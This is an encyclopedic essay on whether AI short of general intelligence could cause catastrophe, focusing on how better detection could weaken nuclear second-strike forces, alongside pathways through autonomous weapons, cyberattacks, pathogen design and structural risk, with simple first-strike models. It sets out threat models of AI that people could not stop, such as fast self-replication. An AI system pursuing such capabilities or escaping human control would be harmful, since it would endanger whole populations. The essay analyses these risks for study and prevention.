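# Catastrophic risks from AI that never reaches general intelligence, and its effects on nuclear and great-power stability

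## What narrow AI, catastrophe and strategic stability mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe without matching the full range of human abilities. Much of the writing on this possibility concerns nuclear war, because AI may change how well states can hide their missiles and how long leaders have to decide whether an attack is real, and peace between nuclear-armed states depends partly on both. Engineered diseases and cyberattacks are the other main candidates. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, point out that the dangers of autonomous weapons get less attention than those of superintelligent machines, though predicting them requires fewer assumptions about how the technology will develop.

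### Three meanings of "narrow"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across essentially all cognitive tasks. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) traced the phrase to military writing, specifically a 1997 article in which Mark Gubrud imagined machines that could take over wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human mind. They also distinguished how many tasks a system can do from how well it does them, which the word "general" tends to blur. The chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, are extremely good at a very narrow range of tasks. The chatbots of 2023 could do a broad range of tasks, but most of them only about as well as an unskilled person.

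AI that never reaches general intelligence can take three forms. The simplest is a narrow AI system, which engineers build for one task or a small family of tasks, such as finding missile launchers in satellite images. The second is a broad model confined to one role. For example, a military could use a large language model (software that learns from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and program) only to summarise intelligence reports. The third is a broad model that works across many roles but still lacks some human abilities.

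Writers on military AI often focus more on the role an AI system plays than on the system itself. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets AGI aside and studies "use cases", algorithms that each complete a specific task. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries about language models even in jobs far removed from the weapons themselves, because a chatbot's output can enter nuclear planning without a label showing its source.

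Sources disagree, however, on which systems count as narrow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, but Morris and colleagues had listed it under "general" three years earlier. Readers therefore have to check which systems a writer means by "narrow AI".

By the end of 2026, the leading models can do a very broad range of tasks, and experts disagree about whether they count as AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that in his view AGI was here, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Scores can also vary widely with the software around a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar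 interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% through the standard setup and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, but finds large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning and social cognition.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, One Useful Thing's review of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, calls the model "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. But Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago.

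Researchers can study the danger without settling this question, because they are asking how much danger would remain if AI never became general. Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities set a similar condition in *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), where he assumed that no transformative AI arrives. Someone who believes that Astra is already an AGI can still ask which dangers do not depend on its breadth. For example, a model that mistakes a flock of birds for a missile does the same harm whether or not it can also do unrelated tasks.

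Narrow AI is not completely separate from general AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that general systems will contribute to progress in narrow military AI. For example, a narrow program that finds missile launchers might exist only because a general model helped develop it.

### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of major societies. An existential catastrophe also permanently destroys humanity's prospects, through either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A nuclear war could be catastrophic without being existential, so an argument that AI makes nuclear war more likely is, on its own, only weak evidence that AI could lead to human extinction.

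*Dark Speculation* (2025) gives four examples of AI catastrophe: disruption of transport and other infrastructure, failure of power grids, the design and release of new pathogens, and military escalation, including unauthorised control of nuclear weapons. The likely scale of loss is unknown for all four and may differ between them.

Besides the familiar risks of accidents and misuse, a technology can create structural risk by changing incentives and conditions for many actors. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes the military version, in which AI changes incentives in ways that make conflict more likely to start or escalate. For example, one government's better sensors can make the world more dangerous by leading another government to doubt that it can rely on its missiles, even if every program works exactly as its makers intended.

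### Why retaliation must survive a first strike

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that many Western commentators of the 1950s were badly wrong to think that owning nuclear weapons was enough to deter an attack.

The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand nuclear missiles and a United States with only ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers. He thought a Soviet attack would still be madness. Wohlstetter answered that bombs deter only if they are likely to reach their targets. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in extremely strong shelters, he put the chance that a bomber would survive the attack on it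 at about one in a million.

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. The main threat to it is a counterforce strike, which targets an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime; it must survive the attack; leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and get their order through; and the weapons must then reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences and destroy their targets. A force that fails at any one of these does not provide a second-strike capability. Most worries about AI concern the force's survival and the decision to fire.

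The Defense Post (2024) judges that the balance was not delicate, contrary to Wohlstetter's fears, because from 1960 the United States began to deploy Minuteman missiles on land and Polaris missiles at sea, which could survive a Soviet first strike. Wohlstetter knew of both missiles and had warned against expecting either to guarantee deterrence. His argument about what deterrence requires still holds, even though he was too pessimistic about the 1960s.

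### How silos, mobile launchers and submarines survive

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press name three ways to protect nuclear forces: hardening them, hiding them, and having enough of them in enough varieties that some survive an attack.

A silo is a reinforced underground shelter from which a land-based missile can fire. Because it cannot move, it relies on being strong enough that only a very accurate strike can destroy it. Missiles have become much more accurate. Lieber and Press estimate that a single warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If an attacker sent one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 would survive at the 1985 rate and about 20 at the 2017 rate. Sending a second warhead at each silo would reduce the 20 to about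 two, if its chance of missing is independent of the first's.

*America's Strategic Deterrent*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that argues for keeping silo-based missiles, stresses that an attacker would have to use a nearly prohibitive share of its best weapons on the silos. That is compatible with the arithmetic, since 400 warheads is a large number. AI that finds hidden objects makes little difference because the silos are not hidden.

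Better detection could matter a great deal for mobile launchers, vehicles that carry, raise and fire missiles and survive by moving and hiding. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that better radar satellites, drones and data processing have since made hiding harder. Guest is more sceptical about the consequences, because an attacker that finds the launchers must still destroy them, and might have to destroy them all at nearly the same moment to avoid retaliation from the rest.

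Missile submarines hide in the ocean. The US government's 2010 review of nuclear policy, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on strategic forces, calls them the most survivable part of the American force. But Lieber and Press write that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during periods of the Cold War. Guest takes some comfort from this, since no nuclear strike followed.

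Bombers are the third leg of the nuclear triad, alongside land-based and submarine-launched missiles. Crews can scatter them quickly in a crisis, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) notes that commanders can recall them if the crisis passes. A country keeps all three so that an attacker would have to destroy missiles in concrete silos, submarines hidden at sea and dispersed bombers at the same time.

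A surviving missile also needs someone to order its launch. Nuclear command, control and communications are the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites some estimates that the American version consists of 250 separate systems. Some fallbacks are much simpler. British submarine captains carry letters with instructions to follow after a nuclear strike on their country.

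### What launch on warning adds

A state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them before the enemy's warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. This protects the missiles, but it relies on the sensors being right about whether an attack is under way.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on launch authority puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russia to the United States at around 30 minutes, and perhaps half that for a missile from a submarine near the American coast. Detection, assessment, the decision and the launch must all happen in that time. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide.

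Launch on warning lets leaders use their weapons before they lose them, or before an attack cuts the links that carry the order. Critics answer that such haste raises the risk of a launch on a false alarm. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of the US posture reply that a president does not have to launch on a warning and that US forces can ride out an attack. That reply depends heavily on forces that can hide. Guest expects that a state which came to rely more on silos would face strong pressure to adopt launch on warning. According to Gebara's (2026) testimony to the US Congress, China, which has been adding silos as well as mobile missiles, is moving in that direction.

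### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or in building forces for a first strike. Horowitz explains that war can still happen under this condition, but only if a government deliberately chooses it because it sees no other way to defend its core interests. The *Introduction* to the 2026 roundtable that includes his article doubts that leaders under extreme time pressure will reason as carefully as the theory assumes.

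Crisis stability concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Suppose two states in a standoff could each destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first. Neither wants war, but each knows that it could lose its arsenal by waiting, and that the other is thinking the same. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. UMBC's *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* measures the resulting instability. Let D1 be the damage one side could inflict by striking first and D2 the damage it could still inflict after absorbing a first strike, and let d1 and d2 be the same quantities for its opponent. Instability is then (D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2), the product of the damage each side loses the ability to inflict if it waits and is struck first. The product is large when both arsenals are vulnerable and zero when either side loses nothing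 by waiting.

Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build more or different weapons in response to a rival. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent recalls a study he led as a US Air Force general on whether defences, shelters and additional weapons could limit the damage from a Soviet attack. He found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such measures with a larger attack, at lower cost. Each round of American spending would have prompted a Soviet response and left Americans no safer. US policy shifted towards a secure second strike instead.

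Strengthening one of these two kinds of stability can weaken the other. A government that fears losing its mobile launchers may build more of them, which makes a first strike less tempting in a crisis but gives its rival a reason to build more too. Lieber and Press use the same logic to argue against arms control, since a smaller arsenal leaves an attacker with fewer targets to hit.

### Routes from narrow AI to catastrophe

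Guest's sketch names four routes from narrow AI to nuclear war:

1. Weakened second strike: AI helps a state to find or disable a rival's nuclear weapons, or persuades leaders that it could.
2. Delegated launch authority: a government hands part of the launch decision to software, which then fires in a situation that its designers did not foresee.
3. Degraded information: hackers tamper with warning systems, or fake recordings and propaganda mislead leaders about what is happening.
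4. Autonomous conventional weapons: machines that select and attack targets on their own cause an incident that escalates, or tilt the conventional balance so far that the weaker side reaches for nuclear weapons.

Guest gives the most weight to a weakened second strike and stresses that the weakness need not be real. A government that wrongly believes its missiles are exposed has the same reason to fire early as one that is right. The belief could also lead to the other dangers. The roundtable's *Introduction* warns that states may respond to vulnerability by adopting launch on warning or giving field commanders the authority to fire. Horowitz expects states that trust their second strike to take fewer dangerous risks with AI.

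Delegation can also happen without anyone deciding on it. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who formally makes the decision. Its users may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors. Blind trust does little harm when a calculator splits a restaurant bill, to use Horowitz's example, but it could do great harm when a program identifies missile launches. If officers defer to such a program, human control over the decision to launch may be a formality.

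AI could also threaten stability between great powers through its effects on smaller wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons and shorter decision times make it harder for great powers to restrain the allies they arm, while synthetic media undermine communication in a crisis. But AI could also help keep crises from escalating. Better analysis of warning data might expose a false alarm, and surveillance from space can give leaders more time to think.

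Narrow AI could cause a catastrophe through biology, without a nuclear war. A biological design tool is an AI model that learns from biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. A tool that is useless outside biology can still help someone make a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature. Tools in this field can be highly capable without being general. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as entirely narrow but superhuman, the top level of performance on their scale.

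Narrow AI could also cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have underestimated AI-powered cyberwarfare. An attack on power grids or transport could do enormous damage by itself, and one on warning systems could start a nuclear war. How much AI adds to the danger depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, who can use the same tools to find and fix their own weaknesses first.

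## The argument over whether catastrophe requires general intelligence

Most discussion of extinction from AI concerns systems that match or exceed human intelligence, as Kasirzadeh notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Someone who shares that focus can accept every route in Guest's sketch as a military problem and still deny that AI threatens humanity's survival before it becomes general. The reasoning is roughly this:

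1. An AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if it could carry out complex long-term plans, or invent powerful technologies, by drawing on many fields at once.
2. Only a system with general, human-like understanding can do that.
3. AI without such understanding is therefore not a major source of existential risk.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) comes close to this argument. An AI trying to invent and deploy advanced nanotechnology, for example, might have to read scientific papers, run experiments, interpret the results and predict how people would respond. The systems of 2022 could not do these things, so "they are not a major source of existential risk".

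McAleese says only that an AI "might need" these abilities, and was judging systems such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The leading models are now much broader. Anyone who defends the conclusion today has to rely on its premises, because pointing out the limits of current systems is no longer enough.

McAleese treats AI and nuclear war as separate risks when considering whether delaying superintelligence would make humanity safer. McAleese guesses that each year of delay would cut the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, and weighs this against dangers that build up in the meantime, such as nuclear war. If narrow AI made nuclear war more likely, this calculation would count the increase as nuclear risk rather than AI risk.

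### When people do the planning

Killing millions of people plausibly takes planning across many fields, but people can do that planning, so an AI does not have to. Nuclear-armed governments have spent decades building missiles, training crews and writing war plans. If such a government lacks only the ability to find its rival's mobile launchers, a program that recognises them in satellite images could provide that ability.

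The same may be true of biology. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, suggest that powerful AI could make it easier for malicious people to design dangerous pathogens. They admit this is speculative but point to AI's success at predicting how proteins fold.

This rebuttal works only if a lack of what AI supplies had been limiting the harm. Autonomous weapons are a useful test. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, asked whether such weapons could by themselves cause a global catastrophe, defined as at least one million deaths within a few years across several regions of the world. In such an attack, a government or terrorist group would choose the targets and release a swarm of small drones, and the software would only have to find people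 and attack them.

In theory, mass-casualty drone attacks would be cheap. Maas and colleagues cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who assumed that a drone costs $100, that half of all attacks fail and that delivery doubles the total cost. Inflicting 100,000 casualties would then take 200,000 drones and $40 million. At the same rates, a million casualties would take two million drones and $400 million, about the price of eight American Minuteman III missiles with their warheads.

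Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could obtain enough drones, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The war in Ukraine has since turned small attack drones into mass-produced weapons, so supply is a weaker limit than it seemed. Their other doubts hold up better. Tiny drones have little range and cannot carry much, and a terrorist group would struggle to prepare such a large attack in secret. Most states that want to be able to kill on this scale have other weapons that can do it.

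They considered AI much more dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons. A drone swarm would have to do all the killing itself, whereas AI combined with nuclear weapons would only have to affect whether someone uses weapons that already exist. That would not require a breakthrough. Even if AI stopped improving, they argue, imperfect image recognition could be enough to change how militaries fight.

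### Raising a danger that already exists

The philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond to one, even if it could not cause the catastrophe directly. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop even worse weapons.

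Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI was already a risk factor in 2022. In the nuclear pathway they trace, competition over AI raises tension between states, which makes a great-power war more likely, and the war could turn nuclear. AI also adds to the tension if it helps cyberattackers more than defenders.

AI could also contribute to catastrophe through domestic politics, without needing to make a plan. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media can spread misinformation and polarise voters. The public may then be less willing to follow health advice in a pandemic, and legislatures may find it harder to pass laws about any large danger. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe covers a permanent global dictatorship, even though humanity would survive it.

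Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found that rivalry between states affected five of their six sources of existential risk, more than any other factor they considered. They rightly call conclusions of this kind "speculative at best". Their diagram of causes does not show how strong each one is. It has an arrow for the carbon emissions from training language models and another for the way a great-power war would make the use of nuclear weapons more likely, though the two are clearly not equally dangerous.

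They also chose not to estimate AI's net effect on existential risk. AI might help prevent a pandemic or expose a false alarm, so their pathways describe how it could raise the risk but do not establish that it does so overall.

A modest proportional increase in a risk can matter when the risk is already large. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year and that military AI raises it by a fifth, to 1.2 percent. The chance of at least one nuclear war over 50 years would rise from about 39.5 percent to about 45.3 percent. The same proportional increase would hardly matter for the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid, which McAleese puts at about one in a million per century.

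### Harm that accumulates

Under both the planning argument and the risk-factor argument, AI can lead to a single disaster, such as a nuclear war. Kasirzadeh calls such a catastrophe decisive when AI causes it directly and abruptly. The standard example is a superintelligence that turns all the world's resources, including people, into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. In what she calls an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken societies over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which they cannot recover.

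She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments, and automation has destabilised the economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people who no longer trust the news or their leaders start to riot. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

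The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A local failure spreads to whatever depends on it, as when the loss of one power station overloads the rest of a grid. Each failure makes the next more likely, until the whole system changes abruptly. A small shock can then do damage it could not have done earlier.

The story is a thought experiment, so it is evidence that such a collapse is conceivable, not that it is likely. It is also not clearly about limited AI, because many people would call its AI systems general. By 2040 in the story, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI systems handle their own maintenance, optimisation and even creative development. Without those systems, the story still has cyberattacks, deepfakes and fast trading algorithms, which need less capable AI but also put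 less strain on society. Kasirzadeh makes a good case that catastrophe does not require one all-powerful machine, which is different from showing that it does not require general AI.

She considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She accepts that the complexity is real and argues that governments should therefore monitor how harms combine across sectors and watch for signs that a threshold is near. This is sensible advice, but nobody yet knows where the thresholds are. She leaves testing the hypothesis with simulations to future work.

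### Unstoppable without being general

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, dispute the premise that only a general system could threaten humanity. They introduce the term "prepotent" for AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try.

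Prepotent AI, meaning AI that would transform the planet in a way people couldn't stop, could kill everyone without aiming to. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the ocean and on Mars. The transformation could easily remove something that people need.

Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might make an AI prepotent. One, technological autonomy, is hardly a narrow skill, since it means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers. Another, manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, would probably also take a broad understanding of people and politics.

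The remaining ability, very fast self-replication, is a better candidate for a narrow threat. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can kill an animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense. The virus only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system, which is a specialised problem.

The comparison with viruses supports their point in principle, but it does not show that anyone could build such a machine. Viruses evolved over a very long time and multiply inside cells that supply almost everything they need. A self-replicating machine would have to find its own energy and raw materials while people tried to stop it. Even if the machine were simple, designing it might take a large team of excellent engineers or a very general AI.

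Critch and Krueger agreed with McAleese about the AI of their time. They wrote in 2020 that existing systems were too limited, in what they could do and in how widely people used them, to pose existential risks. But McAleese thinks a more dangerous system might need broad understanding, while Critch and Krueger think a large enough advantage in one area could be sufficient.

An AI system that falls far short of prepotence can still cause a catastrophe. Software that mistakenly reports a missile attack could help start a nuclear war, even if its operators could have switched it off a minute earlier.

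### Accident, misuse and structure

AI can also make a catastrophe more likely without malfunctioning or being used to do harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, often to hurt people, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and miss this other kind of danger, called structural risk.

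Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Moving an army by rail depended on interlocking timetables, so European governments had to decide quickly whether to mobilise and could not mobilise halfway. On one prominent interpretation, this helped a crisis that few leaders wanted become the First World War, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates the argument better than it proves it.

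Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks by asking what would have prevented the harm. Better motives might prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but changing any one person's behaviour would do little to reduce a structural risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

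The categories overlap in practice. Investigators found that the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision software. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking system because they worried that an overly sensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Competition and office politics had made the accident more likely.

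Similar pressures exist between countries, where no higher authority sets safety rules for the competitors. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. If every government adopts that policy, a mistaken belief that one of them is already pursuing these weapons could lead all of them to build them.

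Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a weakened second strike as a structural risk, and point out that a war that starts this way might not involve any AI. AI could help cause such a war just by making a government less confident that its missiles would survive a first strike, without planning anything or understanding the world. They do not claim to know how plausible this is, because it depends on how much AI can improve surveillance.

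### Whether a contribution counts as AI risk

Defenders of the necessity argument can reply that a nuclear war is a nuclear risk, whatever made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe disagree, writing that it would be correct to say AI had raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI took part in the fighting.

A critic could answer that almost any technology would meet this standard. Satellites and computers have also made missiles easier to find, yet few people describe nuclear war as a satellite risk. The critic has a point about labels, but the label matters less than how likely the war would have been without AI and with everything else the same. If it would have been almost as likely, AI was a minor cause, however many AI systems the two armies were using.

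The best remedy may have little to do with AI. A government that fears AI-assisted surveillance might gain more by making its missiles harder to find than by trying to restrict its rival's software. But nobody will work on the problem if AI researchers and nuclear experts each leave it to the other.

### Extinction or only catastrophe

McAleese's claim is about existential risk, and most of the rebuttals are much stronger when applied to catastrophes that humanity would survive. Maas and colleagues set their threshold at one million deaths, a tiny fraction of the world's population. They also report the researcher Alexey Turchin's view that drone swarms could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in an extensive global war, but would probably never become an existential risk.

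Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause widespread famine, as a way nuclear war could lead to extinction. Whether it would kill everyone depends on climate and agriculture, not on whether AI helped to start the war.

Kasirzadeh's account of gradual collapse faces the same problem, because humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since the world recovered from the disruption of COVID-19. She also offers a more modest version of her hypothesis, about accumulative catastrophic risk, which is easier to defend.

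Narrow AI may be able to help kill hundreds of millions of people even if only general AI could directly cause human extinction. In that case, someone who cares mainly about extinction could reasonably worry more about general AI, but that is no reason for someone who wants to avoid a nuclear war to wait for general AI before worrying about AI.

### Whether many narrow systems add up to a general one

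Another reply is that a large enough collection of narrow systems might amount to general intelligence. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes a future in which people get general capabilities from many specialised AI services, including services that develop new services, without anyone building a single general agent. If a collection like that caused a catastrophe, general intelligence would arguably have played a part.

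A broad definition of "AI system" can obscure whether catastrophe requires general intelligence. Critch and Krueger use the term for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same makers. By that definition, all the military software of two rival countries could count as one system. The definition is convenient for studying interactions among many systems, but counting a collection as one system does not make it generally intelligent.

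A better test is whether the collection can take on unfamiliar tasks without people building a new part for each one. Drexler's services could, because some of them develop others. A program that finds launchers, a program that classifies missile warnings and a program that schedules supply trucks could not, even if one army used all three. They could still be dangerous together, for example if the warning program relied on a mistaken result from the program that finds launchers. But that danger would come from the connection between two narrow programs, without either becoming more general.

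### How fast institutions adopt AI

The arguments about gradual harm and arms races depend on societies and militaries adopting AI quickly enough to matter. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of them, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without resembling a separate species.

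Military experience partly supports them. Maas and colleagues expect armed forces to have trouble buying AI from technology companies, whose development methods and products do not match military requirements. They add that high-profile failures of early systems can make commanders more cautious. Many defence ministries have concentrated on logistics and maintenance, where the benefits are easy to get and mistakes are less dangerous.

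But even if adoption is slow on average, it can be fast in a few places, and that may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems that could engage targets without a human operator. Governments can also react to a technology before their rivals adopt it. A government that expects its rival to have much better surveillance in ten years may start building more missiles now.

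The reply is also less reassuring when people are the source of the danger. Institutions that keep humans in control can prevent a machine from acting alone, but they will not stop a leader who wants to use the machine to prepare a first strike. Besides slow adoption, Kapoor and colleagues rely on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make central. For nuclear forces, that would mean arrangements that still work when a sensor is wrong or a communication link fails.

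### A two-part test

The evidence about narrow AI comes from wars, false alarms, experiments and laboratories, and much of it involves AI only in part. Two questions help to show what a particular case says about the necessity argument:

1. What did the AI add, compared with what people and ordinary software would have done without it?
2. Did that addition need generality, or could a system built for the one task have supplied it?

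A program that finds mobile launchers is evidence of AI risk only if human analysts would have missed those launchers or found them too late. In that case, the program added something important that did not require generality. In McAleese's nanotechnology example, by contrast, the AI would contribute almost everything, from the research to the deployment, and a system built for one task could not do that.

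A language model that recommends a military response in a crisis is harder to classify as narrow or general. Its advice may draw on history, politics and military technology, so a program built only to recognise missiles could not replace it, but the model may still lack many human abilities. A case like this would show that broad ability can be dangerous, but not that catastrophe requires AGI.

If engineers needed a general model to build the launcher-finding program, the danger depended on generality, but only at the design stage.

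## Formal models of first strikes, false alarms and arms races

A program that finds missile launchers is dangerous only if it changes what some government does. Simple models can show how much more accurate the program would have to be to cause such a change. They can expose mistakes in an argument by working out what follows from its assumptions, but they cannot show whether those assumptions are true. Real detection rates and leaders' views of how bad a war would be are secret or unknown, so most of the numbers below are only illustrations.

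### The threshold for striking first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asks whether two governments that both prefer peace could reason their way into a war. In the book version, Schelling (1980) compares them to an armed householder and an armed burglar, either of whom may shoot because he expects the other to.

A government's decision to strike first depends on how much it would lose by wrongly attacking and by wrongly waiting. In a simple model, it loses *a* if it strikes first, whether or not its rival was about to attack, *b* if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If the government puts the probability of being attacked at *q*, its average loss from waiting is *q* × *b*, so it does better to strike when *q* × *b* > *a*, or *q* > *a*/*b*.

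If *b* is 100 and *a* is 90, because the rival would still have many missiles left to retaliate with, the government strikes only if it is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If better sensors let it destroy most of those missiles and *a* falls to 40, it strikes whenever it is more than 40 percent sure, so it could start a nuclear war while believing that peace was more likely than an attack.

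The rival's threshold can fall too, even if its own weapons have not changed. Suppose its leaders believe that the new sensors can find their launchers. Being struck first now looks worse, because they would have little left to retaliate or bargain with. If *b* rises from 100 to 150 while *a* stays at 90, their threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Their estimate of *q* also rises, because they can see that the other side has less to lose by firing first. As Guest pointed out, this can happen even if the sensors do not work, because the costs and the probability are leaders' estimates.

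Schelling found that when both sides simply calculate, each side's fear of the other's fear never turns a small danger of attack into a medium-sized one. In his model, each side has a known chance of attacking by mistake or against its own interest. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5, so a side does better by striking only if the other's chance of attacking is above 0.5. If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, both can see that neither has a good reason to strike, and they hold back. If one side's chance is 0.8, the other strikes in self-defence, and the first side strikes too because it can see that coming.

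A gradual spiral therefore needs something besides calculation. Nervousness, a government that decides by vote, or a warning system that sometimes raises false alarms would be enough, and the last of these matters most for AI.

The formula is alarming only if *a* can fall far. Davis (1989) argued in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* that neither superpower could limit the damage enough to survive as a nation, even by striking first. If *a* and *b* are both close to total destruction, the threshold stays close to 1 and better sensors hardly matter. This objection is strong when both countries have thousands of warheads, but weaker when one has only a few dozen launchers, because a successful first strike could then prevent most of the retaliation.

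*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compared what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose by striking first and by waiting, given their forces at the time, and found no undue instability. It also found that simply cutting the number of weapons might make a first strike more tempting, because the types of weapon and how each country based them mattered more than the number.

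Davis doubted that leaders would decide by comparing costs, and thought desperation and fatalism were more likely to lead to a first strike. A leader might decide that total war was inevitable, or that striking first offered the only chance of survival, however small. But he noted that political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations and care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. A slightly better sensor might therefore greatly affect a desperate leader's decision without affecting a calm leader's at all.

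The formula also leaves out time. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, points out that a state which expects to lose its second-strike capability may have a reason to attack before the technology exists. Its rival could promise never to use the advantage, but nothing would force the rival to keep that promise.

### How many launchers survive

How far *a* can fall depends on how many of the rival's weapons survive the attack. Suppose the rival has 100 mobile launchers, and the attack destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is *p*^100.

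| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Most of the danger comes from the last few percentage points of improvement in the chance of destroying each launcher. Raising that chance from 60 to 90 percent would be an impressive feat of engineering, but the attacker would still have only about one chance in 38,000 of destroying every launcher.

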